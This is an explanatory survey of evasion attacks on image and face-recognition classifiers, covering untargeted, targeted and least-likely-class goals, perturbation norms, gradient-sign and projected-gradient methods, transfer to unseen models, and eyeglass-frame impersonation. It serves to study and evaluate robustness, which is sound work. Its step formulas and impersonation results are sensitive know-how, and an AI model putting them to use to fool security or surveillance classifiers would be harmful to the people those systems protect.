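# Untargeted, targeted and least-likely-class goals and confidence margins in evasion attacks

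## Classifiers, scores and the size of a change

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The change is usually small, and often too small for a person to notice. In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the attacker controls the data that reach a deployed model but does not interfere with its training. Researchers usually test these attacks on images, because an attacker can slightly raise or lower the value of every pixel.

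An attacker may want any wrong label, one particular wrong label, or a wrong label given with high confidence. Research on deep networks began with the second goal. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label they had picked beforehand. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. This method only pushes the input away from its correct label, and any error became the usual aim.

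Comparing these aims takes two measurements: how strongly a classifier favours each class, and how far the attacker has moved the input.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier computes one number for each class, the logit, and outputs the class with the highest. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything. To turn them into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

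pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and m is the number of classes. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the most probable class is the one with the highest logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is e (about 2.72) times as probable.

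All the worked calculations use the same small made-up classifier. Its input is a pair of numbers (u, v). The unchanged input is (0, 0), where the correct class is Y and the four wrong classes are A, B, C and D.

| Class | Logit | Weights on (u, v) | Logit at the start | Probability at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y (correct) | 4 | (0, 0) | 4 | 72.0% |
| A | 3 + u | (1, 0) | 3 | 26.5% |
| B | 2v | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.3% |
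| C | −2 + 2u | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.18% |
| D | −3 − 3.5u | (−3.5, 0) | −3 | 0.07% |

The logit of Y is constant. Raising u raises the logits of A and C, raising v raises the logit of B, and the logit of D rises only when u goes negative. This example has two inputs and linear logits so that anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. A real image classifier has thousands of inputs, and its logits are nonlinear functions of them.

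The standard training measure of how wrong a prediction is is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a stated label. At the start, the loss is −log 0.72, or 0.33, for label Y and 7.33 for label D. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss on correct labels. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, either to raise the loss on the correct label or to lower it on a label they choose.

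*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to the stated label's logit is that label's probability minus 1, and with respect to any other logit is that class's probability. In the example, with Y as the label, this gives −0.28 for Y, +0.26 for A, +0.013 for B and less than 0.002 for C and D. So an attacker who only wants to raise the loss on Y starts by pushing almost entirely towards A.

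### Measuring the change

Write δ for the change, the list of differences between the altered input and the original. Three ways of measuring its size dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them as follows for images:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
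- L∞ is the largest difference in any single coordinate.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on whether they are measured by the L0, L2 or L∞ norm. In a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L∞ of 0.1. Flipping one pixel from black to white gives 1 on all three. The first change is therefore ten times smaller than the second by L∞, but nearly three times larger by L2. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best, because none matches human perception perfectly. Any figure for the size of an attack therefore needs to be given with the norm used.

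Once the norm is fixed, the attacker can either search for the smallest δ that achieves the goal, or set a budget ε in advance and search for the most damaging δ whose size is at most ε. In both versions, the altered input must remain valid, so every pixel value in an image must stay between black and white. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack programs, calls the two versions MinNorm and FixedBudget. Researchers usually score MinNorm attacks by the mean or median size of the successful changes, and FixedBudget attacks by the success rate, which is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds within ε.

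The costs contain more information than a success rate. Anyone who knows the cost for every test input can read off the success rate at any budget, since it is the share of inputs whose cost is no more than ε. A success rate at one budget is a single point on that curve. The two kinds of attack also leave the input in different places. A smallest-change attack has no reason to go further once the label flips, so it ends up just past the point where two classes tie. An attack with a budget goes on raising the loss for as long as the budget lasts, and Cinà and colleagues point out that this favours confident mistakes at the price of larger changes. (An attacker can also demand confidence outright, by setting a required margin, κ.)

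On a real network, the size of the smallest successful change is usually impossible to compute exactly. An attack program finds a change that works but may not be the smallest, so the size it measures is an upper bound. How loose the bound is depends a good deal on the program. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and, for each image, took the smallest successful change that any of them found as the best available estimate. Only a few attacks did better than the rest, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results.

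### The distance to a boundary

For a classifier whose logits are linear functions of the input, such as the five-class example, an exact formula gives the size of the smallest input change that makes another class's logit equal the current class's. The boundary between two classes is the set of inputs where their logits are equal. With linear logits this boundary is flat, so it is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

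Let k be a wrong class, with logit z_k and weights w_k, and let z_Y and w_Y be the same for the correct class. At the start, Y leads by the gap z_Y − z_k. A change δ adds w_k · δ to one logit and w_Y · δ to the other, so the two tie when

(w_k − w_Y) · δ = z_Y − z_k

The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their L2 lengths. Hence δ must have a length of at least the gap divided by the length of w_k − w_Y, and a δ that points straight along w_k − w_Y needs no more than that:

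distance = (z_Y − z_k) / ‖w_k − w_Y‖₂

A class can be far away because its logit is low or because its weights differ little from those of Y, so that moving the input hardly changes the gap between their logits. For Y and A, the gap is 4 − 3 = 1 and the difference in weights, (1, 0), has length 1, so the distance is 1. The nearest tie is at (1, 0), where Y and A both score 4 and the other three classes score 0, 0 and −6.5.

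Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this formula into an attack on real networks. A network's logits are roughly linear near any given input, so DeepFool makes a linear approximation, uses the formula to find the nearest boundary, moves the input there, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Because this tends to put the input on the boundary itself, DeepFool enlarges the final change by 2% to cross it. The method is greedy and not guaranteed to find the minimum change, but in the paper's experiments it found slightly smaller changes than the method of Szegedy and colleagues, in far less time.

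For L∞, the formula keeps its numerator but divides by the sum of the absolute weight differences instead of their L2 length. That sum has one term per input coordinate, so for an image it has a great many terms. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a class has n weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε in the direction that helps the attack moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even when ε is fixed. In their best-known example, a change of 0.007 per pixel, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

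### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method applies that reasoning to the loss. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each input coordinate, and the attacker moves every coordinate by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss on the correct label)

Taking only the sign of each slope makes sense under an L∞ limit. Each coordinate can move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move, so even one with a tiny slope might as well move the full distance. In the five-class example, the slope at the start is 0.27 along u and 0.03 along v, both positive. A step with ε = 1.2 leads to (1.2, 1.2), where A scores 4.2 and Y scores 4, so the attack succeeds. This change has an L2 length of 1.7, although anything just over 1 would have been enough, and the move along v did not raise A's score.

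The method is quick because it needs only one gradient per image. At ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. But it is a poor way to measure the smallest change that fools a classifier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that its changes were typically about five times as large as DeepFool's, and more than ten times as large on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

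A single step also trusts the slope at the starting point all the way to the edge of the budget, and on a curved function that slope soon goes out of date. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient each time. After each step they clipped every pixel back into the permitted range. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an original value X and a proposed value X′, the clipped value is

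min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′))

so a pixel never strays more than ε from where it began. They moved each pixel by 1 per step and used roughly ten steps for a budget of 8. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, one large step halved the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 even at the smallest budgets, then gained almost nothing more until ε passed 32. The repeated version did better at budgets below 48. In the five-class example repetition would change nothing, because the signs of the two slopes stay positive along the whole path.

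Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the same procedure as projected gradient descent, a general method for optimising a function inside a fixed region. Here the function is the loss and the region is everything within the budget. The search could get stuck on a minor peak and miss a much higher one, so they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different places, but the final losses were similar, with no outliers. An isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist, but the results suggest that an attacker who relies on gradients would rarely find it.

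### Known models and unseen ones

All of these methods need gradients, and exact gradients require the model's weights. NIST calls an attack with full knowledge of the system white-box, and one with little or no knowledge black-box. An attacker without the weights can still make an adversarial example on another model, the surrogate, and submit it to the model they want to fool, the victim. They may train the surrogate on the victim's answers to their queries, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues did against commercial services in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016).

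This works because separately trained models share some of their mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits using one small network and tested them on a slightly larger one. The larger network misclassified 6.6% of them, compared with 100% for the network they were made for. Stronger random noise caused no errors in the larger network.

Success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on the victim. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used ResNet-50 as the surrogate to attack 1,000 photographs, with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and any wrong label counting as success. Ten small gradient-sign steps gave an error rate of 99.6% on ResNet-50. The same images gave 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on ViT, a transformer with a quite different design. One large step gave a much lower error rate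 on the surrogate (49.2%) but higher rates on VGG-16 (54.6%) and ViT (11.9%). Presumably the small steps fit the change to details of ResNet-50 that other models lack. Later methods lose less of their effect on other models. GRA, for example, reached 97.5% on the surrogate, 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT.

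## Any wrong class or a chosen one

The success rate of an attack depends on which labels count as a success. Write C(x′) for the label that a classifier gives to the changed input x′, y for the correct label, and t for a wrong label that the attacker fixes in advance. Four goals recur in the literature, and each is a set of inputs that the attacker tries to reach:

- Untargeted: all x′ with C(x′) ≠ y.
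- Targeted: all x′ with C(x′) = t.
- Source-target: all x′ with C(x′) = t, where the attacker starts only from inputs of one class. An example is an attack that turns stop signs, and nothing else, into speed-limit signs.
- Confidence reduction: all x′ on which the probability of y is below some threshold τ, whether or not the label changes.

In the five-class example, the classifier assigns class Y wherever u lies between −2 and 1 and v is below 2. Every point outside that strip belongs to a wrong class. A lies to the right of the strip, B above it, D to its left, and C to the right of A, beyond u = 5. An untargeted attacker may end up in any of these four regions, but an attacker who has chosen C must reach C's region, which is the most distant.

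### Why a targeted success is also an untargeted one

A classifier gives every input exactly one label, so a wrong label is always one of the wrong classes. The untargeted set is therefore the union of all the targeted sets:

{x′ : C(x′) ≠ y} = the union, over every t ≠ y, of {x′ : C(x′) = t}

Any input that reaches a target class also meets the untargeted goal, but the reverse does not hold. At (1.1, 0), A scores 4.1 and Y scores 4, so an untargeted attack succeeds, while an attack targeting B, C or D fails. The minimum perturbation for an untargeted attack is therefore the smallest of the minimum perturbations for the individual targets.

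Carlini and Wagner accordingly describe an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate way of attacking every wrong class and keeping the closest result. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, lists that procedure as one of two usual ways to make untargeted examples. The other is to lower the probability of the correct class directly, which takes one run instead of 999 on ImageNet's thousand classes. But an untargeted attack is certain to need no larger a change than a targeted one only if both find the smallest possible changes. A program that aims for the class that looks nearest at the start can miss a closer one, so someone who tests a defence with a single untargeted program may overestimate its strength.

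Confidence reduction overlaps with the untargeted goal but is not the same. If the label has changed, some wrong class is at least as probable as y, so y has a probability of at most 50%. If y has a probability below 1/m, where m is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the label has changed. Between those values, the label may or may not have changed. In the five-class example, a move to (0.5, 0) lowers the probability of Y from 72% to 61% but does not change the label. This satisfies an attacker with τ = 0.65 but not an untargeted one.

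### What researchers call the goals

The list of four goals comes from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015): confidence reduction, misclassification, targeted misclassification and source/target misclassification. In targeted misclassification, as the paper defines it, the attacker needs no starting image and may invent any pattern of speckles that the network classifies as a digit. The paper includes "fooling images" in this category, such as a picture that looks like noise to a person but that a network labels a television with high confidence. Source/target misclassification starts from a specific input. For example, the attacker adds speckles to an existing image of a digit until the network classifies it as a different digit. Most later authors use "targeted attack" for an attack that starts from a given input, which is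 source/target misclassification in the 2015 terms.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), another survey, keeps the four goals and ranks them by difficulty, with confidence reduction as the easiest. The union relation justifies putting misclassification before targeted misclassification, but the place of confidence reduction depends on τ. With τ above 50%, any change of label achieves it, but with τ below 1/m it is harder than misclassification. Few people have studied confidence reduction, and according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), research on adversarial examples had not explored it by then. TextAttack, a toolkit for attacking language classifiers, offers it as an option. Its untargeted test normally checks whether the top label differs from the correct one, but if the user sets a maximum score, it checks only whether the correct label's score has fallen below that maximum.

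In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call untargeted attacks "error-generic" and targeted ones "error-specific". They avoid "targeted" because security researchers were already using it for an attack on particular inputs, such as one user's, as opposed to an indiscriminate attack on everyone. *Security Matters* (2018) describes the same confusion between targeting an input and targeting an output. The two choices are independent, so a spammer may want one particular message to get any wrong label, or every message to get the same wrong label.

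All of these schemes assume one label per input. A driving system that labels every pixel of a street scene allows for finer goals. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues sort these into several kinds in *The Attack Generator*. With a static target, the attacker forces one fixed output, such as an empty street, whatever is in front of the camera. With a dynamic target, the attacker removes the pedestrians from the output and leaves the rest unchanged. An attacker can also shift or shrink the pedestrians in the output, so that they seem to be somewhere else or further away.

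### The loss for each goal

The fast gradient sign step described earlier is untargeted: it follows the gradient of the loss on y uphill. A targeted attacker wants to go downhill on the loss for t, so the step becomes

x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss on t)

The label in the loss must change with the sign. A minus sign with the true label y makes the classifier more confident in the correct class, and a plus sign with the target label t moves the input away from the target class.

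In the five-class example, the untargeted step increased both u and v. The gradient of the loss on D is (3.77, 0.03), so the minus sign makes the targeted step decrease both. With ε = 2.1, the step moves the input to (−2.1, −2.1), where D scores 4.35 and Y scores 4.

Biggio and Roli use the scores themselves instead of the cross-entropy. For any class k, they define

Ω = (highest score among the classes other than k) − (score of k)

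The untargeted attacker sets k = y and maximises Ω, which becomes positive exactly when some wrong class overtakes y. The targeted attacker sets k = t and maximises −Ω, the target's lead over its strongest rival, also called the margin.

The remaining goals need no new loss. Confidence reduction uses the untargeted loss and stops when the confidence falls to τ. A source-target attack uses the targeted loss and adds only a restriction on which inputs the attacker starts from.

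### Two classes

Many security classifiers have just two labels, such as malware and benign. The union then has a single member, so the untargeted and targeted goals are the same. Their gradient steps also point in the same direction. The probability of t is 1 − p, where p is the probability of y, so raising the loss on "malware" and lowering the loss on "benign" both lower p. The gradients differ only in length, which is scaled by 1 − p for the untargeted loss and by p for the targeted one. A method that uses only the gradient's signs ignores this difference.

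Research on evasion began in this setting. Biggio and Roli trace it to work in 2004 on spam filters, which attackers evaded by disguising suspicious words and adding innocent ones. The attacker didn't need to choose a target class, because a message that is no longer labelled spam is labelled legitimate. The distinction between untargeted and targeted goals matters again when a malware scanner also identifies the malware's family. An attacker who gets a file labelled as the wrong family has achieved the untargeted goal, but the scanner still blocks the file.

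### Wrong compared with what?

"Wrong" needs a reference point, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three in use:

- Prediction change: C(x′) differs from C(x), the classifier's own first answer.
- Corrupted instance: C(x′) differs from the correct label of the original input.
- Error region: C(x′) differs from the correct label of the changed input.

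The three definitions agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and the change is too small to alter the correct label. Suppose instead that the correct label of (0, 0) in the five-class example is A, while the classifier outputs Y. The corrupted-instance definition then counts an attack as successful even if the attacker changes nothing. Moving the input to (1.1, 0) changes the output to A, which the prediction-change definition counts as a successful attack even though it corrects the classifier's mistake.

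The error-region definition matters when changing an input also changes its correct label. If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8, and the classifier also answers 8, the classifier is right, but the corrupted-instance definition still counts this as a mistake. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition for this reason, and they show that the three definitions can give very different robustness figures on simple logical rules. However, the error-region test needs a correct label for every changed input, and these labels are usually unavailable. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition instead.

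Many papers on images avoid the problem by assumption. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) assumes that the classifier labels the original input correctly and that a small change doesn't alter the true label. Without the first assumption, inputs that were already misclassified inflate the results. Carlini and Wagner note that if any wrong label will do, an attack on a classifier with 80% accuracy doesn't need to change 20% of the inputs. If the attack fools the classifier on half of the other inputs, the error rate is 60%, but the attack's success rate on inputs it had to change is 50%. In a targeted attack, an existing mistake helps only if the wrong label is t.

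### Landing in a third class

A targeted attempt can leave the correct class and miss the target. In the five-class example with B as the target, the loss on B has the gradient (0.27, −1.97), so the targeted step decreases u and increases v. Decreasing u helps at first because it keeps down the score of A, the strongest wrong class. But it also raises D's score faster than increasing v raises B's. With ε = 2.1 the input lands on (−2.1, 2.1), where D scores 4.35, B scores 4.2 and Y scores 4. No other budget helps, because the label stays Y below 2 and is always D above 2. Many small steps do reach B, because the slope along u changes sign at about u = −1, well before D becomes the top-scoring class.

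The attempt with ε = 2.1 fails as a targeted attack but succeeds as an untargeted one. A batch of targeted attempts therefore has both a targeted and an untargeted success rate, and the difference between them is the share of attempts classified as neither the true class nor the target.

### When the correct class stays near the top

Some systems pass on a classifier's five best guesses rather than just the top one. In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, Zhang and Wu checked where the correct class ranked after attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had labelled correctly. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack reached its target every time, but the correct class was still among the top five in 87% of cases, and its average rank was 2.6. After untargeted projected gradient descent, the correct class was in the top five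 in only 6.7% of cases and its average rank was 306.5, but this attack generally changed the images much more. The results differ because Carlini and Wagner's objective is satisfied once the target ranks first, wherever the correct class ends up, while an untargeted loss keeps pushing the correct class down.

The top-k untargeted goal requires that y not be among the k highest-scoring classes. With k = 1 this is the ordinary goal, and each increase in k shrinks the set of inputs that meet it. As *TkML-AP* (2021) notes, success at one k guarantees success at every smaller k but not at a larger one. In the five-class example, pushing Y out of the top two means raising two other classes above Y's score of 4. The smallest change that does this goes just past (1, 2), where A and B both tie with Y, at an L2 distance of 2.24, compared with 1 for the ordinary goal.

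Zhang and Wu propose a targeted version, the ordered top-k attack. The attacker chooses a list of k wrong classes. The attack succeeds if the classifier ranks those classes first, in that order, which also pushes the correct class out of the top k. Zhang and Wu tried lists of up to ten classes, and *QuadAttack* (2023) later extended this to twenty.

### Hiding a face or borrowing one

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face-recognition networks. They call the untargeted goal dodging and the targeted goal impersonation. Dodging is enough for a shopper who wants to escape surveillance, but a thief who wants to unlock someone else's phone has to be recognised as its owner.

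When the researchers edited only the eyeglass frames in digital photographs, dodging worked every time on all three of their networks. Impersonating a randomly chosen person worked every time on the networks trained to recognize 10 and 143 people, and in 91.67% of attempts on the one trained to recognize 2,622. They suspect that with so many classes, the regions classified as other people lie between some attackers and their targets.

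Three of the researchers then wore printed frames in front of a camera, each testing them against two of the networks. Dodging succeeded in at least 80% of the images in all six trials, although one man needed larger frames in one trial. He was the only person with glasses in that network's training data, so glasses made the network more likely to identify him. Impersonation succeeded in over 87% of the images in four trials and in about 16% in the other two. Even the lower rate may be enough to open a door that allows unlimited attempts. *Invisible Mask* (2018), which describes an attack with infrared lights hidden in a cap, reports a similar gap between the two goals. Dodging succeeded 100% of the time, while a workable light pattern for impersonation was found in just over 70% of cases.

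An operator can also refuse any identification whose probability is too low. With a threshold of 0.85, the success rate of one impersonation that Sharif and colleagues tried fell from 88% to 75%, and that of another fell from 88% to 48%. The threshold doesn't hinder dodging, because an attacker whose identification is refused still goes unrecognised.

Some attackers need something between the two goals. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) cites the case of a lawyer whose firm was suing a company, which reportedly used face recognition to keep her out of its venues. Being mistaken for a colleague might not have helped her, because the company might have barred the colleague too. Her goal would be any label outside the list of barred people, which is the union of the targeted sets for everyone not on that list.

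In face verification, the union relation itself no longer holds. A verification system turns each photograph into a point in an abstract space and declares a match if two points are closer than a threshold, rather than choosing one name from a list. One photograph can therefore match two people if their points are less than twice the threshold apart. Nazari and colleagues exploited this with nine altered images of one face that together matched over 57% of the people in a test database.

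An impersonator may therefore still match their own face, which would expose a wanted criminal applying for a licence under another name. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, measured how often this happens by making impersonation examples on one network and testing them on others. On the unseen networks, the examples matched the intended person in 25.6% of cases on average, but avoided a match with the attacker, known as dodging, in only 2.2% of cases on one network and 18.2% on another. The researchers then optimised for both goals together, erased the least important parts of the change to each image, and filled the gaps with changes that favour dodging. The dodging rates rose to 7.3% and 36.4%, while the impersonation rate stayed about the same, at 26.6%.

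## Random, easiest, hardest and least-likely targets

The cost of a targeted attack depends on which wrong class the attacker picks. In the five-class example, the cost of a target is the length of the shortest move from (0, 0) to a point where that class ties for the highest logit:

| Target | Probability at the start | Nearest tie for first place | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.5% | (1, 0) | 1 |
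| B | 1.3% | (0, 2) | 2 |
| C | 0.18% | (5, 0) | 5 |
| D | 0.07% | (−2, 0) | 2 |

For the same classifier and input, someone who targets only A will report a perturbation size of 1, and someone who targets only C will report 5. A figure for a targeted attack therefore means little without the rule for choosing t.

### Every class, or one at random

Carlini and Wagner choose the average-case target uniformly at random from the wrong classes. For the attacker's best and worst cases, they attack every wrong class and report the one that was easiest or hardest to reach. In the example, the best case is A, the worst case is C, and the average is (1 + 2 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 2.5. A single random draw gives 1, 2 or 5, so an average-case figure needs many inputs to be stable.

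The same rules give different success rates under a fixed budget. With an L2 budget of 2.1, an attacker can reach A, B and D but not C. The best case succeeds because it requires only one class to be within reach, while the worst case fails because it requires all of them. A random target succeeds 75% of the time.

Attacking every class is practical when there are few of them. For handwritten digits it takes nine attacks per image, and Carlini and Wagner show the result for every pair of digits. Turning a 7 into a 6 was perhaps the hardest, and it was one of the few L2 attacks that left a visible difference. ImageNet would need 999 attacks per image, so they drew 100 target classes at random and used the easiest and hardest of those as the best and worst cases. Sampling makes the two cases look closer together than they are, because the easiest and hardest of 100 random classes are, on average,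 only about the tenth easiest and tenth hardest of all 999.

### Targets picked by rank

Another way to control difficulty is to rank the classes by their probability on the unchanged image and always target the class at the same rank. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, targeted the classes ranked 2nd, 10th, 100th, 500th and 1000th. They argue that random targets make results fluctuate, because it is easier to get a cat classified as a dog than as an airplane. If every image gets its 10th-ranked class, the targets should be about equally hard.

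Some datasets assign a target to each image. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with the targets the organisers had specified. This lets different papers attack the same targets, but one set of targets can't show how much a result depends on the choice of target. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested low-ranked targets, and they warn that the usual easy settings can make comparisons between attacks misleading.

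### The least-likely class

The class ranked last is called the least-likely class. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues proposed it as a target because they found many untargeted errors uninteresting. ImageNet has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. For a good classifier, the least-likely class is usually very different from the correct one, so an attack that reaches it might make the classifier mistake a dog for an airplane.

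If p(k | x) is the probability that the model gives to class k on the unchanged input x, the target is

t = the class k with the smallest p(k | x)

The attack then takes small targeted steps, starting from x′₀ = x:

x′ₙ₊₁ = clip(x′ₙ − α · sign(gradient at x′ₙ of the loss on t))

α is the size of one step, and "clip" applies the same limit to each pixel as in the untargeted version. The attacker chooses t once, from the unchanged input (D in the five-class example), and keeps it even if another class becomes less likely during the attack.

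### Where untargeted errors land

Later work supports the complaint about sled dogs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks on pictures of cats mostly produce the label "dog". An ordinary network represents cats and dogs as nearby points in its last hidden layer. The paper suggests that this closeness steers the attack toward "dog", and it even describes untargeted attacks as targeted.

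Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, counted 289,244 such errors. They started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to two vision transformers. The researchers made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the others. They used projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget of 38/255 and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with κ = 20, and both attacks pushed each image towards a selected class. An example counted if the network being tested gave it neither that class nor the correct one.

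For each adversarial example, Ozbulak and colleagues checked how the wrong label had ranked on the unchanged photograph. It had been in the top five in 71.1% of cases and in the top three in 59.6%. The correct class always ranked first, so the top five contained only four wrong classes. If the errors had been spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes, about 0.4% would have fallen in those four. The top-five rate was nearly the same for the two attacks, at 71.5% and 70.5%.

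The researchers also used ImageNet's class hierarchy, which groups classes by meaning. Of the 53,294 examples made from images of the dog family, 84.6% were labeled as another member of that family. The family has 130 classes, so about 13% of errors would have stayed inside it if they were spread evenly. But smaller groups of animals show the same tendency, with 71.4% staying inside the group for the 59 bird classes and 51.3% for the 13 cat classes.

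Many groups of man-made objects behave differently. Only 23.4% of the examples made from garments were labelled as another garment, and only 1.6% of those made from mechanisms were labelled as another mechanism. Yet in 63.8% of the errors on mechanisms, the wrong label was among the network's top five for the original image, so a network can evidently rank a class highly even when it is a different kind of object.

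One reason may be that the network classifies by appearance. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) used DeepFool to attack GoogLeNet on 800 photographs of dogs. The new labels tended to belong to classes with similar visual patterns, though in a few cases this similarity led to a label quite unrelated in meaning.

The method of Ozbulak and colleagues may itself favour nearby classes. They checked each image after every step and stopped once it was adversarial, so many of their examples probably lie just past the first boundary they crossed. A different kind of attack can favour other classes. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that applies an optimised image filter. With a mild filter, a ResNet labelled 39.1% of the successful adversarial images "window screen". Spider webs, harps and shopping baskets were also in the top five, which suggests that the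 filter adds a texture of fine lines. A stronger filter produced an entirely different top five, led by "swing" at 20.1% and "mountain bike" at 10.4%.

### Plausible mistakes or successful attacks?

Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as an adversarial success. They think many of the errors they counted were plausible mistakes, and they want researchers to consider the categories of the wrong labels when evaluating untargeted attacks.

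A wrong label from a similar class still meets the untargeted goal, which requires only that the label be wrong. All seven networks had labelled the original photographs correctly, so the errors came from the changes made to the images. Similar classes can also differ in ways that matter. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) studies attacks that use text to mislead image classifiers, in which the new label often differed from the attack text. The paper counts every wrong label as a success, on the grounds that any error can be harmful in a critical system, for instance if the system mistakes one road sign for another.

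Ozbulak and colleagues also give road signs as an example of a dangerous error, so the two papers disagree less than it seems. They rightly object to treating a success rate on ImageNet as a measure of danger. An untargeted success rate of 90% could come almost entirely from mistaking one dog breed for another. Those successes would still be valid, but the rate doesn't measure how serious they are.

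Targeted attacks that come close raise a similar question. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tests attacks on image search services, which don't choose from a fixed list of labels. If the target is "hen", the paper's broader success rate also counts other birds, and objects that share the shape, texture or colour of a hen. Such a measure depends on someone's judgement of which results are close enough to count.

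### Least-likely targets on screen and on paper

Aiming for the least-likely class was an effective way to cause errors in general. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, Kurakin and colleagues found that the attack caused errors on most images even at fairly small budgets. In samples of 102 images with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, Inception v3 labelled none correctly after this attack, compared with 26.5% after the untargeted iterative attack and 30.4% after a single untargeted step.

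The untargeted goal is only certain to be easier for attacks that find the smallest possible change, and the attacks here don't look for it. One possible reason the harder goal produced more errors is that the loss on the correct label is almost flat when the classifier is very confident, so its slopes can be too small to compute reliably, whereas the loss on the least-likely label is steep from the start.

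Kurakin and colleagues then printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped the photographs and classified them again. They defined the destruction rate as the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after this treatment. With randomly chosen images, the rates were:

| Budget ε | One untargeted step | Many untargeted steps | Many steps to the least-likely class |
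|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

At ε = 16, 87.5% of the one-step examples remained adversarial after being photographed, but only 27.8% of the least-likely-class examples did. The two methods differ in both target and number of steps, but the middle column separates these effects because it uses the same step size and number of steps as the last column. Taking many steps raised the destruction rate from 12.5% to 40.4%, and aiming for the least-likely class raised it further to 72.2%. Each figure comes from about a hundred images, so small differences between them mean little, but the order of the three methods is the same at every value of ε.

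"Survived" here means that the label was still wrong, whatever it was. If the attack had made the classifier label a dog as an airplane, the photographed image counted as a survivor even if the classifier now labeled it as another breed of dog. The share that kept the least-likely label can't have been higher than these survival rates and may have been much lower.

In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues used only images that the attack had caused the model to misclassify with at least 80% confidence. They expected these images to survive better, and the destruction rate did fall to 5.1% for one untargeted step at ε = 16. But it rose to 60.0% for many untargeted steps and to 87.5% for the least-likely class. They suggest that iterative attacks often reach such high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that a camera doesn't preserve.

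Digital changes to the images gave the same ranking of the methods. Altering the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class examples and fewer than 5% of the others. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the iterative attacks.

### Least-likely targets in adversarial training

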